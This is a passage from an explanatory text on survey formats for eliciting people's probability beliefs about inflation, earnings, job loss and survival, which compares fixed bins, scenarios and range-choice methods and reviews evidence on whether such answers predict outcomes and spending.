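In *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024) compared this format with the SCE's bins, using a November 2020 survey of a large panel of American households run by the market research company Nielsen. The same people answered both questions and also gave a point forecast, so differences between the formats can't come from comparing different groups.

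| Expected inflation, in percent | Bins | Point forecast | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 2.8 | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| Average with less weight on extreme answers | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Median | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Level that the highest tenth of people reached | 10 | 18 | 34 |

Inflation at the time was 1.2 percent, but a tenth of respondents gave scenarios that implied 34 percent or more. This shows the main weakness of letting people enter any number. Bins prevent such answers, but they hide the views of people who do expect very high inflation.

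Both formats produced many odd answers. About 30 percent of people put some probability in all ten bins, including the one for deflation of 12 percent or more, which Americans have had no reason to expect since the early twentieth century. In the scenario format, 26 percent effectively gave only one inflation rate, either by repeating it or by giving it all the probability, and another 16 percent gave two. When the same people answered scenario questions about unemployment, 83 percent gave three distinct scenarios. They could evidently handle the format, so inflation may be a harder subject for them than unemployment.

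The formats differed most on the chance of deflation. The bins implied up to 33.5 percent and the scenarios 1.3 percent. The higher figure is hard to believe because the researchers had removed anyone whose point forecast was below −1 percent, so hardly anyone left in the sample had said they expected deflation. But the scenario figure may be too low, because a person asked for a "low" inflation rate will probably think of a small positive number, even though the instructions mention negative ones.

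A respondent may also misunderstand the task and give a rate that she considers low for inflation in general, such as 2 percent, whether or not she thinks that rate is possible next year.

Scenarios matched people's point forecasts much better than bins did. When one person's point forecast was a percentage point higher than another's, her implied mean was 0.61 points higher with scenarios but only 0.11 points higher with bins. Part of this gap arises because the researchers treated the top bin as ending at 16 percent. Someone whose point forecast is 25 percent can enter 25 again as a scenario, but the mean implied by her binned answers can't exceed 16.

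Of the three questions, the binned one gave the lowest average for inflation but the highest for unemployment, at 10.5 percent, against 9.4 for point forecasts and 8.8 for scenarios. Spreading the probability evenly over the bins gives a mean of zero for the SCE's inflation bins and about 11 percent for the seven unemployment bins. Both binned averages were closer to these means than the averages from the other questions were, as they would be if people started from an even spread and adjusted too little.

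The choice of format can change which groups seem to expect more inflation. People with higher incomes expected slightly higher inflation than others of the same age, sex and education when the question used bins, but lower inflation when it used scenarios. Women expected higher inflation than men in both formats, but the gap was 0.6 points with bins and 0.9 with scenarios.

Scenarios are most widely used in surveys of businesses. *Surveying Business Uncertainty* (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2019) describes a monthly survey that has used them since 2014 and had covered 1,743 American firms by October 2019. Executives name five possible growth rates for their own firm's sales, from lowest to highest, and give each a probability. Preset bins would work badly here because a utility may expect growth of 1 or 2 percent, while a start-up may expect anything from −40 to 150 percent.

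Most of these executives run companies or manage their finances, and the researchers found that nearly three-quarters of the examples about risk in three leading finance textbooks use discrete scenarios or probability distributions. The survey still asks each executive about only one subject a month, so that it takes about five minutes. The US Census Bureau has put similar questions to about 50,000 factories, and a monthly survey of British firms has used them since 2016. They may not work as well with households, a quarter of whom gave only one scenario out of three.

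### Lowest, highest and most likely

A respondent can also describe her beliefs without probabilities, by giving the lowest inflation rate she expects, the highest, and the most likely. The researcher then has to assume a shape for the distribution.

The simplest shape is a lopsided triangle that starts at the lowest rate, peaks at the most likely and ends at the highest. If Carmen says 0, 3 and 12 percent, the mean of her triangle is

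(0 + 3 + 12) / 3 = 5.

This is almost a percentage point above the 4.05 percent that her bins gave under the midpoint method. The triangle gives a 15 percent chance of inflation above 8 percent, but she had said 10 percent. The mean also depends heavily on how she reads the word "highest". If she takes it to mean the worst case imaginable and answers 20 percent instead of 12, her mean rises to 7.7 percent, though she has only added a remote possibility.

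Lora Pavlova compared this format with the SCE's bins in a 2025 article. *A choice-based approach to the measurement of inflation expectations* (Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann, 2025) reports that fewer of Pavlova's respondents expected deflation when they gave three numbers, and that measured uncertainty was 0.6 to 1 percentage point lower.

An older Italian version, which Luigi Guiso, Tullio Jappelli and Luigi Pistaferri used in a 2002 study of earnings, replaces the most likely value with one probability. The respondent gives a lowest and a highest value, and then the chance that the outcome will be above the point halfway between them. Carmen's halfway point is 6 percent, and she might put a 22 percent chance on inflation above it. If the researcher spreads her probability evenly within each half, her mean is

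0.78 × 3 + 0.22 × 9 = 4.3.

The extra question shows which half of the respondent's range is more likely, so a remote worst case distorts the estimate less than it does with the triangle. The drawback is that people have to give a percentage again, though only one.

People may not be able to report the ends of their range reliably. *Eliciting Expectations* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants formed beliefs about percentage changes from a distribution that the researchers had chosen. Volatility estimates based on confidence intervals, in which a person names a low and a high value, were unreliable. People who built a full distribution gave more accurate means and volatilities. The experiment was about finance and didn't test this three-number format, but any method that relies on a stated range could have the same weakness.

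### Choosing between two ranges

Goldfayn-Frank and her co-authors designed a format that doesn't require respondents to state probabilities. A respondent first gives the lowest and highest inflation rates she thinks possible. The survey then shows her two ranges, and she picks the one she thinks is more likely to contain next year's inflation rate. The survey keeps shrinking the range she picks until the two seem about equally likely to her. The dividing line between them is her median, because she thinks inflation is as likely to be above it as below it. The idea goes back to work by the philosopher Frank Ramsey published in 1931.

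Their example is a respondent who thinks inflation could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent:

| Step | Lower range | Upper range | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 10 | 10 to 20 | Upper |
| 2 | 0 to 15 | 15 to 20 | Lower |
| 3 | 0 to 12.5 | 12.5 to 20 | Lower |

Her first choice puts the median above 10 percent, and the next two put it below 15 and then below 12.5. The next dividing line would be 11.25, halfway between 10 and 12.5. The procedure stops once a new line is within 1.5 points of the last one, so it records 11.25 percent as her median.

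It then divides each half the same way. Two more choices between 0 and 11.25 put her lower quartile at about 7.0 percent, and two between 11.25 and 20 put her upper quartile at about 12.3. After seven choices, the researcher knows four ranges that each hold about a quarter of her probability. Spreading the probability evenly within each range gives a mean of about 10.2 percent.

An early mistake is hard to undo. If she chose the lower range by mistake in the first step and answered correctly after that, the line would move to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75 percent, and the procedure would record a median of 8.75 percent. Both quartiles would also be affected, because the procedure searches for them on either side of the median.

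The researchers tested the format in two online surveys, one of 811 people in Britain in September 2023 and one of 4,018 people in the United States in November 2024. They registered their plans for both in advance. Official inflation was 6.3 percent in Britain and 2.6 percent in the United States. Some of the British respondents saw the SCE's bins centred on their own point forecasts, so the British survey also tested personal scales, and did so with researchers other than those who proposed them.

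| | UK: SCE's bins | UK: centred bins | UK: choices | US: SCE's bins | US: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average implied mean | 5.09 | 6.27 | 6.21 | 2.75 | 3.99 |
| Average standard deviation | 3.78 | 3.14 | 1.46 | 3.36 | 1.30 |
| Average chance of deflation | 13 percent | 7 percent | 1 to 3 percent | 17 percent | 4 percent |
| Correlation with point forecast | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

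Centred bins and choices gave nearly the same average for expected inflation, although respondents had to do very different things in each. This is some evidence that the SCE's scale was lowering the British answers. But measured uncertainty was more than twice as high with centred bins as with choices.

The low American correlation for the SCE's bins came mostly from people who had put some probability on deflation of 12 percent or more, and without them the correlation was 0.6. When the researchers asked Americans in the choice group for the lowest inflation rate they thought possible, only 11 percent gave a negative number.

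Some of the apparent certainty in the choice format comes from its first question, which asks for a lowest and a highest inflation rate. A median American respondent might answer 2 percent and 5 percent, which limits the standard deviation of her distribution to at most 1.5 points. She would then settle her median with a single choice, between 2 to 3.5 percent and 3.5 to 5 percent, and the procedure would record it as either 2.75 or 4.25 even if she had exactly 3.5 in mind. On average, the Americans made about one choice for each of the three dividing lines, and at least a tenth of them made none. When inflation is low, the result therefore depends largely on the range people state at the start.

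Respondents rated the format about as difficult as the bins and were no more likely to quit. The Americans finished it slightly faster.

### Which answers do people stand by?

Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues also showed the American respondents figures calculated from their own answers, without saying where the figures came from. The respondents then said whether each figure seemed about right.

| Share of respondents | SCE's bins | Choices |
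|---|---|---|
| Implied median is about right | 58 percent | 60 percent |
| It should be higher | 26 percent | 20 percent |
| It should be lower | 17 percent | 20 percent |
| Implied chance of deflation is about right | 46 percent | 56 percent |
| It should be higher | 12 percent | 26 percent |
| It should be lower | 42 percent | 18 percent |

The bins did almost as well as the choices for the median but much worse for deflation. This is surprising because the deflation figure that respondents rejected was just the sum of the probabilities they had typed into the five deflation boxes a moment earlier. Partition dependence would explain the result. The choices seem to err in the other direction, but by less.

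The spending test is harder to interpret. Before measuring expectations, the researchers randomly split people into five groups and gave four of them information from professional forecasters, such as their average forecast or the highest rate they considered likely. This changed people's expectations for reasons unrelated to their income or personality. The researchers then estimated how those changes affected people's views on whether it was a good time to buy durable goods, property or a car. In theory, someone who expects prices to rise faster should be keener to buy now.

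With the choice format, higher expected inflation made all three purchases slightly more attractive. With the bins, it made property significantly less attractive and had no clear effect on the other two. The authors take the choice-format result as a sign of better measurement. That inference depends on the theory being right, and other studies have found mixed results. People may also expect higher inflation to bring higher mortgage rates, in which case a negative answer about property would make sense.

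A laboratory experiment avoids this difficulty, because the researchers knew the correct answers. Participants saw 20 numbers drawn from a set of 100, some positive and some negative, and then described their beliefs about another draw using either the SCE's bins or the choice format. Nothing in the task mentioned inflation. One set of numbers was symmetrical and the other had a long upper tail. The middle participant's errors were:

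| | Bins, symmetrical | Bins, long tail | Choices, symmetrical | Choices, long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.1 | −1.4 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Standard deviation | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Chance of a negative number | +11 points | +11 points | −3 points | −10 points |

The choices came closer to the true mean and spread in both cases. This is the best evidence that the SCE's bins overstate uncertainty, rather than that the alternatives understate it. The advantage of choices was less clear for negative numbers. The true chances of a negative number were 21 percent for the symmetrical set and 26 percent for the other, and people who used choices underestimated the second by more than a third. They seemed reluctant to name a negative number as their lowest value. This error would matter little in a country where deflation is very unlikely, but elsewhere it could hide a real fear of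 deflation.

### Comparing the formats

| Format | Anchoring | Burden | Needs probabilities? | Outliers | Comparability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bins | Strong pull from the survey's ranges | Up to ten percentages | Yes | Open bins contain them | Same question every time, but the pull varies with inflation |
| Bins centred on own forecast | Pull towards the person's own forecast | One rate and up to ten percentages | Yes | A mistaken forecast moves the whole scale | Follows inflation, but each person has different bin limits |
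| Scenarios | No ranges, though "low" and "high" may steer people | Three or five rates, with a percentage for each | Yes | A serious problem | Follows inflation, with no common limits |
| Lowest, highest and most likely | Little from the survey | Three rates | No, apart from one percentage in the Italian version | An extreme limit moves the mean | Follows inflation, but researchers assume the shape |
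| Choices between ranges | Pull from the person's own stated limits | Two rates and a few choices | No | Extreme limits affect the result | Follows inflation, but researchers assume the shape of the tails |

Most of this evidence comes from researchers who were testing their own proposals. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues designed the choice format, and Becker and colleagues had argued against fixed scales before they tested personal ones. Boctor and colleagues compared two formats that others had popularised, but some of them had already criticised bins for suggesting answers to respondents. No study compared all the formats on similar groups of people. The finding that fixed bins exaggerate expectations of deflation is still fairly secure, because several teams reached it with different methods in three countries. The evidence for ranking the alternatives against one another is much weaker.

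### The case for keeping fixed bins

The New York Fed has asked the same binned question since 2013, and that record would be hard to replace. In the American survey, average expected inflation was 1.2 points higher with choices than with bins. By comparison, the SCE's headline one-year median rose by 0.9 points between February and September 2026. A switch wouldn't necessarily move the median by the full 1.2 points, which is a difference in averages, but readers could easily mistake the effect of the new format for a large change in public expectations.

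Fixed bins also give everyone the same ranges, so researchers can compare the percentages with results from other central banks that use similar scales and read tail risks directly from the answers. Personal scales lack this advantage. For example, on a scale centred on 3 percent, the limits nearest to 8 percent are 7 and 11, so researchers must assume how the probability is spread between them to estimate the chance of inflation above 8 percent.

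The choice format has a bigger problem with tails. In the example that started from 0 to 20 percent, the top quarter of the respondent's probability lies somewhere between 12.3 and 20. Spreading that quarter evenly over the range gives a 13 percent chance of inflation above 16 percent. If she thinks anything above 14 is barely possible, her actual probability is close to zero, but a researcher couldn't tell this from her answers.

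Altig and colleagues rejected preset bins for firms but accept that such bins may work well for inflation, where researchers and respondents can agree on the plausible range. That agreement can end quickly. German households put an average of 2 to 4 percent of their probability in the top bin before February 2022, and more than 11 percent by that September. A series based on an unchanged question is therefore less consistent than it looks, because the question distorts answers more when inflation is far from the centre of the scale.

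A survey could run both versions for a while and use the average gap between them to link the old series to the new. But the gap probably changes with inflation. Suppose fixed bins pull answers a fifth of the way to zero, as in the earlier example, and the new format measures beliefs perfectly. The gap then grows from 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points when expected inflation rises from 3 to 8 percent, so an adjustment estimated at 3 percent would be one point too small at 8 percent.

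Becker and colleagues (2023) suggest a more expensive compromise, in which some respondents keep the original bins and others get an adjusted scale whenever inflation is unusually high or low. This preserves the old series and measures how much results from the two scales differ in those periods. If the SCE split its 1,200 respondents equally, the sampling error in each half would be about 1.4 times as large as it is now, because sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

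Each respondent should probably stay with one version of the question. The German researchers followed 737 households that answered in May, June and July 2022, some of which saw the higher scale only in June. When those households went back to the original bins, they seemed to keep part of the higher outlook they had reported in June. The SCE could avoid this by giving the new version only to people who are joining. Everyone leaves within a year, so the old version would be phased out by then.

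A new scale for inflation can also affect answers to other questions. After the inflation question, the German survey asked everyone about local house prices, using the original bins. People who had seen the higher inflation scale put about 4 percentage points less probability on the largest rises in house prices, and their answers were more likely to have two peaks. Most of the other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. But the SCE uses the same ranges for inflation and national home prices, so changing one question could disturb both series.

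## Whether the answers predict outcomes and choices

Manski wanted economists to collect probabilities so that they could predict what people will do. People's answers therefore need some connection to events and decisions outside the survey. These two connections have to be tested separately, because an answer can predict one without predicting the other. For example, the homeowner Lena overstated her flood risk, but her answer explained why she bought a flood barrier.

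### One answer and many outcomes

A single outcome can contradict a probability answer only if the answer was 0 or 100 percent. Suppose a worker says she has a 30 percent chance of losing her job within a year, and she keeps it. She may have been exactly right, because people with a 30 percent chance of losing their jobs keep them seven times out of ten, but her true chance could also have been 3 percent or 70 percent.

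Researchers therefore group people who gave similar answers and compare each group's average answer with its event rate, the share of the group for whom the event happened. A hypothetical survey of 1,000 workers might give these results:

| Group | Workers | Average stated chance of job loss | Workers who lost their jobs | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low answers | 500 | 4 percent | 10 | 2 percent |
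| Middling answers | 300 | 20 percent | 30 | 10 percent |
| High answers | 200 | 40 percent | 40 | 20 percent |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 16 percent | 80 | 8 percent |

Every group of workers overstated its risk of job loss by a factor of two, but the answers still rank the workers well. Those who gave high answers were ten times as likely to lose their jobs as those who gave low ones. A researcher can use the unadjusted answers to identify who is at risk. To forecast the number of job losses, she could halve the answers, as long as workers exaggerate by the same factor next year.

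Bad luck or good luck could also produce a gap between the two percentages. If the 200 workers in the third group really had a 40 percent chance each, we would expect 80 job losses, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 7.

The actual 40 is almost six standard deviations below the expected number, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap if workers lose their jobs independently of one another. But a recession costs many people their jobs at once, and workers who allow for that possibility will seem too pessimistic in every year without one. A fair test needs data from several years, including some with recessions.

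Checking people's expectations against what later happened to them requires finding the same people again, which takes time and money. Manski describes two substitutes. He and Dominitz compared the expectations of people they interviewed in 1994 with what a new sample reported in 1995, and other researchers have used historical records. These methods can reveal a bias in the average answer, but they can't show whether the people who gave high chances were the ones who experienced the event.

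### Who lives longer

The Health and Retirement Study asks people for their chances of living to 75 and to 85, then interviews them again every two years. Hurd and McGarry (2002), in *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival*, followed 11,090 people who were 46 to 65 years old in 1992. By the second interview 183 of them had died, 10,642 were alive, and the survey had lost track of 265. Those who died had given themselves an average 45 percent chance of reaching 75, compared with 65 percent among the survivors.

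Sick people know they are sick, so the answers might add nothing to a medical history. To check this, the researchers compared people with similar incomes, smoking habits and diagnosed diseases, among other things. Those who answered 100 percent were about 1.6 percentage points less likely to die within two years than those who answered 0, a large difference given the average death rate of 1.7 percent. The difference shrank to 0.9 points when the researchers also accounted for how people rated their own health, but it remained statistically significant.

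The death of a parent also lowered people's stated chances without changing how they rated their health, which suggests that they were forecasting and not just describing how they felt. However, nobody could have used the answers to pick out the 183 people who died. Even the full set of medical and financial facts did little to explain who died, and adding the stated chances improved the fit by only 7 percent.

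These results are about ranking. Two years of deaths can't show whether 65 percent was the right chance of reaching 75, so for that Hurd and McGarry turned to life tables, which use current death rates at each age to calculate how many people will survive to a later one. For people born from 1931 to 1941, the percentages were:

| | Stated chance of reaching 75 | Life table | Stated chance of reaching 85 | Life table |
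|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 66.3 | 74.6 | 46.0 | 43.8 |
| Men | 62.2 | 59.4 | 38.8 | 24.2 |
| Everyone | 64.5 | 67.7 | 42.7 | 34.9 |

The average reported chance of living to 75 is close to the life table partly because women were too pessimistic and men slightly too optimistic. Women's advantage over men was 15 points in the life table but only 4 in the answers. The survey left out people in nursing homes and other institutions, so its participants should live a little longer than the tables imply, but that can't explain why women and men erred in opposite directions.

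Some errors also affect the ranking. Former smokers gave themselves almost the same chance of reaching 75 as people who had never smoked, although their death rate was about 53 percent higher than that of otherwise similar people. Scaling everyone's answers up or down can't fix this.

Elder (2007), in *Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study*, suggests that people are too optimistic about reaching 85 because many answer as if the risk of dying didn't rise with age. If a 65-year-old's risk were the same every year, her chance of living 20 more years would be the square of her chance of living 10 more, so a 70 percent chance of reaching 75 would imply a 49 percent chance of reaching 85. The true figure is lower because the yearly risk climbs steeply. For an American man in 1992, it was under 2 percent at 65 and over 12 percent at 85. Yet 46 percent of the 65-year-olds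 in the study gave a chance of reaching 85 at least as high as the square of their chance of reaching 75.

Elder could follow deaths until 2004. Death rates fell steadily as the stated chance of reaching 75 rose, and the death rate of people who had said 50 percent was between those of people who had said less and people who had said more. So the 50s were informative here, unlike most of the 50s that Gouret examined in the stock questions. But people who had said 100 percent had a higher death rate than people who had given any other answer above 50. More than a tenth of them had died, although hardly anyone in the sample had reached 75 yet.

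The answers were less useful for older people. Among people under 65, a stated chance 10 points higher went with a survival rate 1.3 points higher. Among those 65 and over, life tables predicted survival far better than people's own answers did, with a fit of 0.11 against 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison favours the tables because they account for age, which matters a great deal in a group that includes both 66-year-olds and 88-year-olds. But the oldest people were also far too optimistic. About 9 percent of those aged 85 to 89 survived to 2004, roughly a quarter of the average chance they had given themselves of living even longer.

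Elder's most worrying result for a monthly survey is that the average answers of people aged 55 to 65 barely moved between 1992 and 2004, even though American death rates fell. By 2004 their stated chance of reaching 75 was more than 10 percentage points below the life table. The answers distinguished healthier people from sicker ones, but someone who used the averages to track longevity would have missed the improvement.

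### Pay and jobs

Future earnings are more like inflation than survival is, because they can take many values. In 1998, Dominitz tested earnings expectations with the preliminary 1993 version of the Survey of Economic Expectations, asking respondents about their weekly pay again a year later. Hurd and McGarry report that people's expectations predicted their later earnings and were positively related to changes in their earnings. The second result is more impressive because most people earn about as much next year as they do now, so a person could predict her later earnings fairly well by repeating her current pay.

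Such a study tests the centre of people's distributions better than the spread. To test the spread, a researcher would check what share of people had actual pay between the lower and upper quartiles of their own distributions. A share of about half would mean that their stated uncertainty was about right, while a share of only a fifth would mean that they had been too sure of themselves.

The pattern for job loss resembles the hypothetical table. Melvin Stephens in 2004 and Nathaniel Hendren in 2017 both found, using the Health and Retirement Study, that workers' stated chances of losing a job partly predicted who would lose one. But *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021), a study from Australia's central bank, reports that workers typically overestimated the risk, whether they had given a low chance or a high one. They still overestimated it when people who resigned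 were counted as having lost their jobs. The American adults whom Manski discusses were about right on average, so the size of the bias seems to vary between countries or periods.

Andreas Mueller, Johannes Spinnewijn and Giorgio Topa found in 2021, partly with data from the Survey of Consumer Expectations, that job seekers who reported a higher chance of finding work were more likely to find it. But the long-term unemployed were much too optimistic about their chances.

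In November 2026, Audoly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Workers Predict Job Finding and Job Loss?*, compared SCE respondents' beliefs about losing and finding jobs with actual rates from the Current Population Survey. That survey is much larger, but it interviews different people, so this kind of comparison tests the average belief and not each person's. The periods also have to match. The SCE asks about job loss over the next twelve months, while the Current Population Survey interviews people for at most four months in a row. If 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each month, and the risk is the same for everyone, the chance over a year is

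1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11.4 percent.

The true share would be lower if the same workers kept losing their jobs. Beliefs about finding work are harder to check, because the SCE asks workers to imagine losing the job they have. People who are actually looking for work may have worse prospects than the average worker would have after losing a job.

Apart from any bias, the average answer is slow to reflect whether the job market is getting better or worse, according to Du, Monninger and colleagues (2025) in *Perceived Unemployment Risks over Business Cycles*. They compared the SCE's job expectations with forecasts that a machine-learning model could have made at the time, and found that people's beliefs lagged behind changes in the actual risk. For 1978 to 2013, before the SCE existed, they had to estimate what people would have said. If beliefs do lag, a rise in the average chance of job loss, like the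 one in November 2026, may partly reflect a deterioration that began months earlier.

### One inflation rate for everyone

Nearly all of these tests use percent-chance questions about events in people's own lives. Binned questions about inflation are much harder to check against outcomes, because there is only one inflation rate for all 1,200 respondents to forecast.

Consumer prices rose by about 7 percent in 2021, so the outcome was in the SCE's 4-to-8 bin for every respondent. Someone who had given that bin a 10 percent chance a year earlier wasn't necessarily wrong, since events with a 10 percent chance do happen. If a thousand others had given the same answer, the evidence against them would be no stronger, because there was still only one inflation outcome. With job loss, by contrast, a thousand workers provide a thousand outcomes in a single year.

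By June 2026 the SCE had covered only 13 separate twelve-month periods, and several of those belonged to a single inflation surge and its aftermath. Researchers can tell that households didn't foresee the surge, but they will have to wait for more outcomes to learn whether inflation that households give a 10 percent chance happens about one time in ten. For now, the best test of the inflation answers is whether people act on them.

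### Putting money on it

Juster had already shown that stated probabilities can predict car purchases, but the households he studied were forecasting their own behaviour. A harder test is whether people's beliefs about the outside world correlate with the choices those beliefs should influence.

In 2007, Dominitz and Manski used the 2004 answers to the Health and Retirement Study to examine how stock ownership varied with the chance people gave that a stock fund would gain value over the next year. Among men and women, married and unmarried, ownership rose substantially as the stated chance went from 0 to about 90 percent. It then dipped slightly between 90 and 100, which Manski couldn't explain. People who said 100 percent also departed from the pattern in Elder's survival data, so perhaps some of those who choose the top of the scale don't think much about their answers.

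The result bears on the old question in finance of why many households own no stocks, even though stocks have earned more on average than safe assets. In 1995 the economists Michael Haliassos and Carol Bertaut doubted that differences in beliefs could be the reason, since a household should want to own some stocks if it expects them to earn even slightly more than safe assets. This assumes that households do expect stocks to earn more, but in the Michigan survey the average person saw only a 42 percent chance of a gain. Someone who expects to lose money on stocks would avoid them for that reason alone.

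Beliefs may not drive the decision, though. People who own stocks for other reasons, such as a pension plan at work, may follow the market and become more optimistic about it. Education or wealth could make people both more optimistic and more likely to invest. Manski says the findings are consistent with beliefs affecting portfolios but don't prove that they do.

An experiment gives researchers more control. In a 2015 study, Olivier Armantier and several co-authors asked people what inflation they expected, then had them choose, for real money, between an investment whose payout depended on future inflation and one that paid a fixed amount. For example, if the choice were between $103 in a year and $100 plus that year's inflation, someone who expected 5 percent inflation should take the inflation-linked option, and someone who expected 1 percent should take the $103.

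Most people chose roughly as their stated expectations implied. Those who didn't tended to be less educated, less numerate and less financially literate. This partly answers the objection that survey respondents have no reason to tell the truth, because people who had made up their inflation figure would have had little reason to risk money on it.

The experiment is the most direct evidence that people's answers about inflation reflect beliefs they act on. It is also easier to interpret than studies of ordinary spending, because theory clearly predicts which investment someone who expects high inflation should choose, but not whether she should buy a car sooner or put it off. In the American test of the choice-based format, the apparent effect on spending also depended on how the question was asked. But the investments in the experiment made inflation impossible to ignore, and the same people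 may never think about it when they sign a lease or ask for a raise.

### Does uncertainty change what people spend?

An economist who only needs the centre of each person's beliefs could use point forecasts. The extra work of collecting probabilities is easier to justify if how uncertain each person is also affects their behaviour.

Uncertain households may make different choices from confident ones for reasons other than their uncertainty. They often have unstable jobs, and they may also expect worse times on average. Researchers can address the first problem by giving randomly chosen people information that changes their beliefs. To separate the effect of uncertainty from that of the expected level, they need at least two kinds of information that change the two by different amounts.

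Suppose one message raises expected economic growth by 1 point and lowers uncertainty by 1 point, and people who read it spend 3 percent more than people who read nothing. A second message lowers uncertainty by the same amount but doesn't change expected growth, and its readers spend 2 percent more than people who read nothing. If the two effects simply add together, lower uncertainty accounts for 2 points of the 3 percent increase in spending, and higher expected growth accounts for the other 1.

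In a study published in 2024, Olivier Coibion and four co-authors gave randomly chosen groups of households in the euro area information about expected economic growth, how uncertain that growth was, or both. They then asked about spending in later surveys. After accounting for changes in expected growth, they found that people who had become more uncertain made lasting cuts to their monthly spending. Because the information was assigned at random, unstable jobs or gloomy personalities can't explain the result.

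This strongly supports Manski's view that economists should measure uncertainty, but it is weaker support for bins. The uncertainty was about economic growth, not inflation, and the researchers measured it with the older Italian format, in which respondents give three answers instead of filling in ten boxes.

New York Fed researchers have linked spending to the SCE's own measures of uncertainty. According to an October 2025 summary of their work on the bank's research blog (Liberty Street Economics, *26 posts on "Survey of Consumer Expectations"*), more uncertain households spend a larger share of any extra income, although the increase levels off at high uncertainty. This is compatible with the European result, even though the two may seem opposed. A worried family may cut back overall to build up savings, and then feel able to spend more of an unexpected $100 than a family that had never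 cut back.

The link depends on how well the SCE ranks households by uncertainty. A bias that doubled everyone's measured uncertainty wouldn't change the ranking. But the SCE's bins are wider further from zero, which can make people who expect large changes look more uncertain than they are. Part of what looks like an effect of uncertainty could therefore come from the size of the change people expect. Giving information to randomly chosen people wouldn't remove this problem by itself, because a message that raised their expected inflation could move their answers into wider bins and so raise their measured uncertainty.
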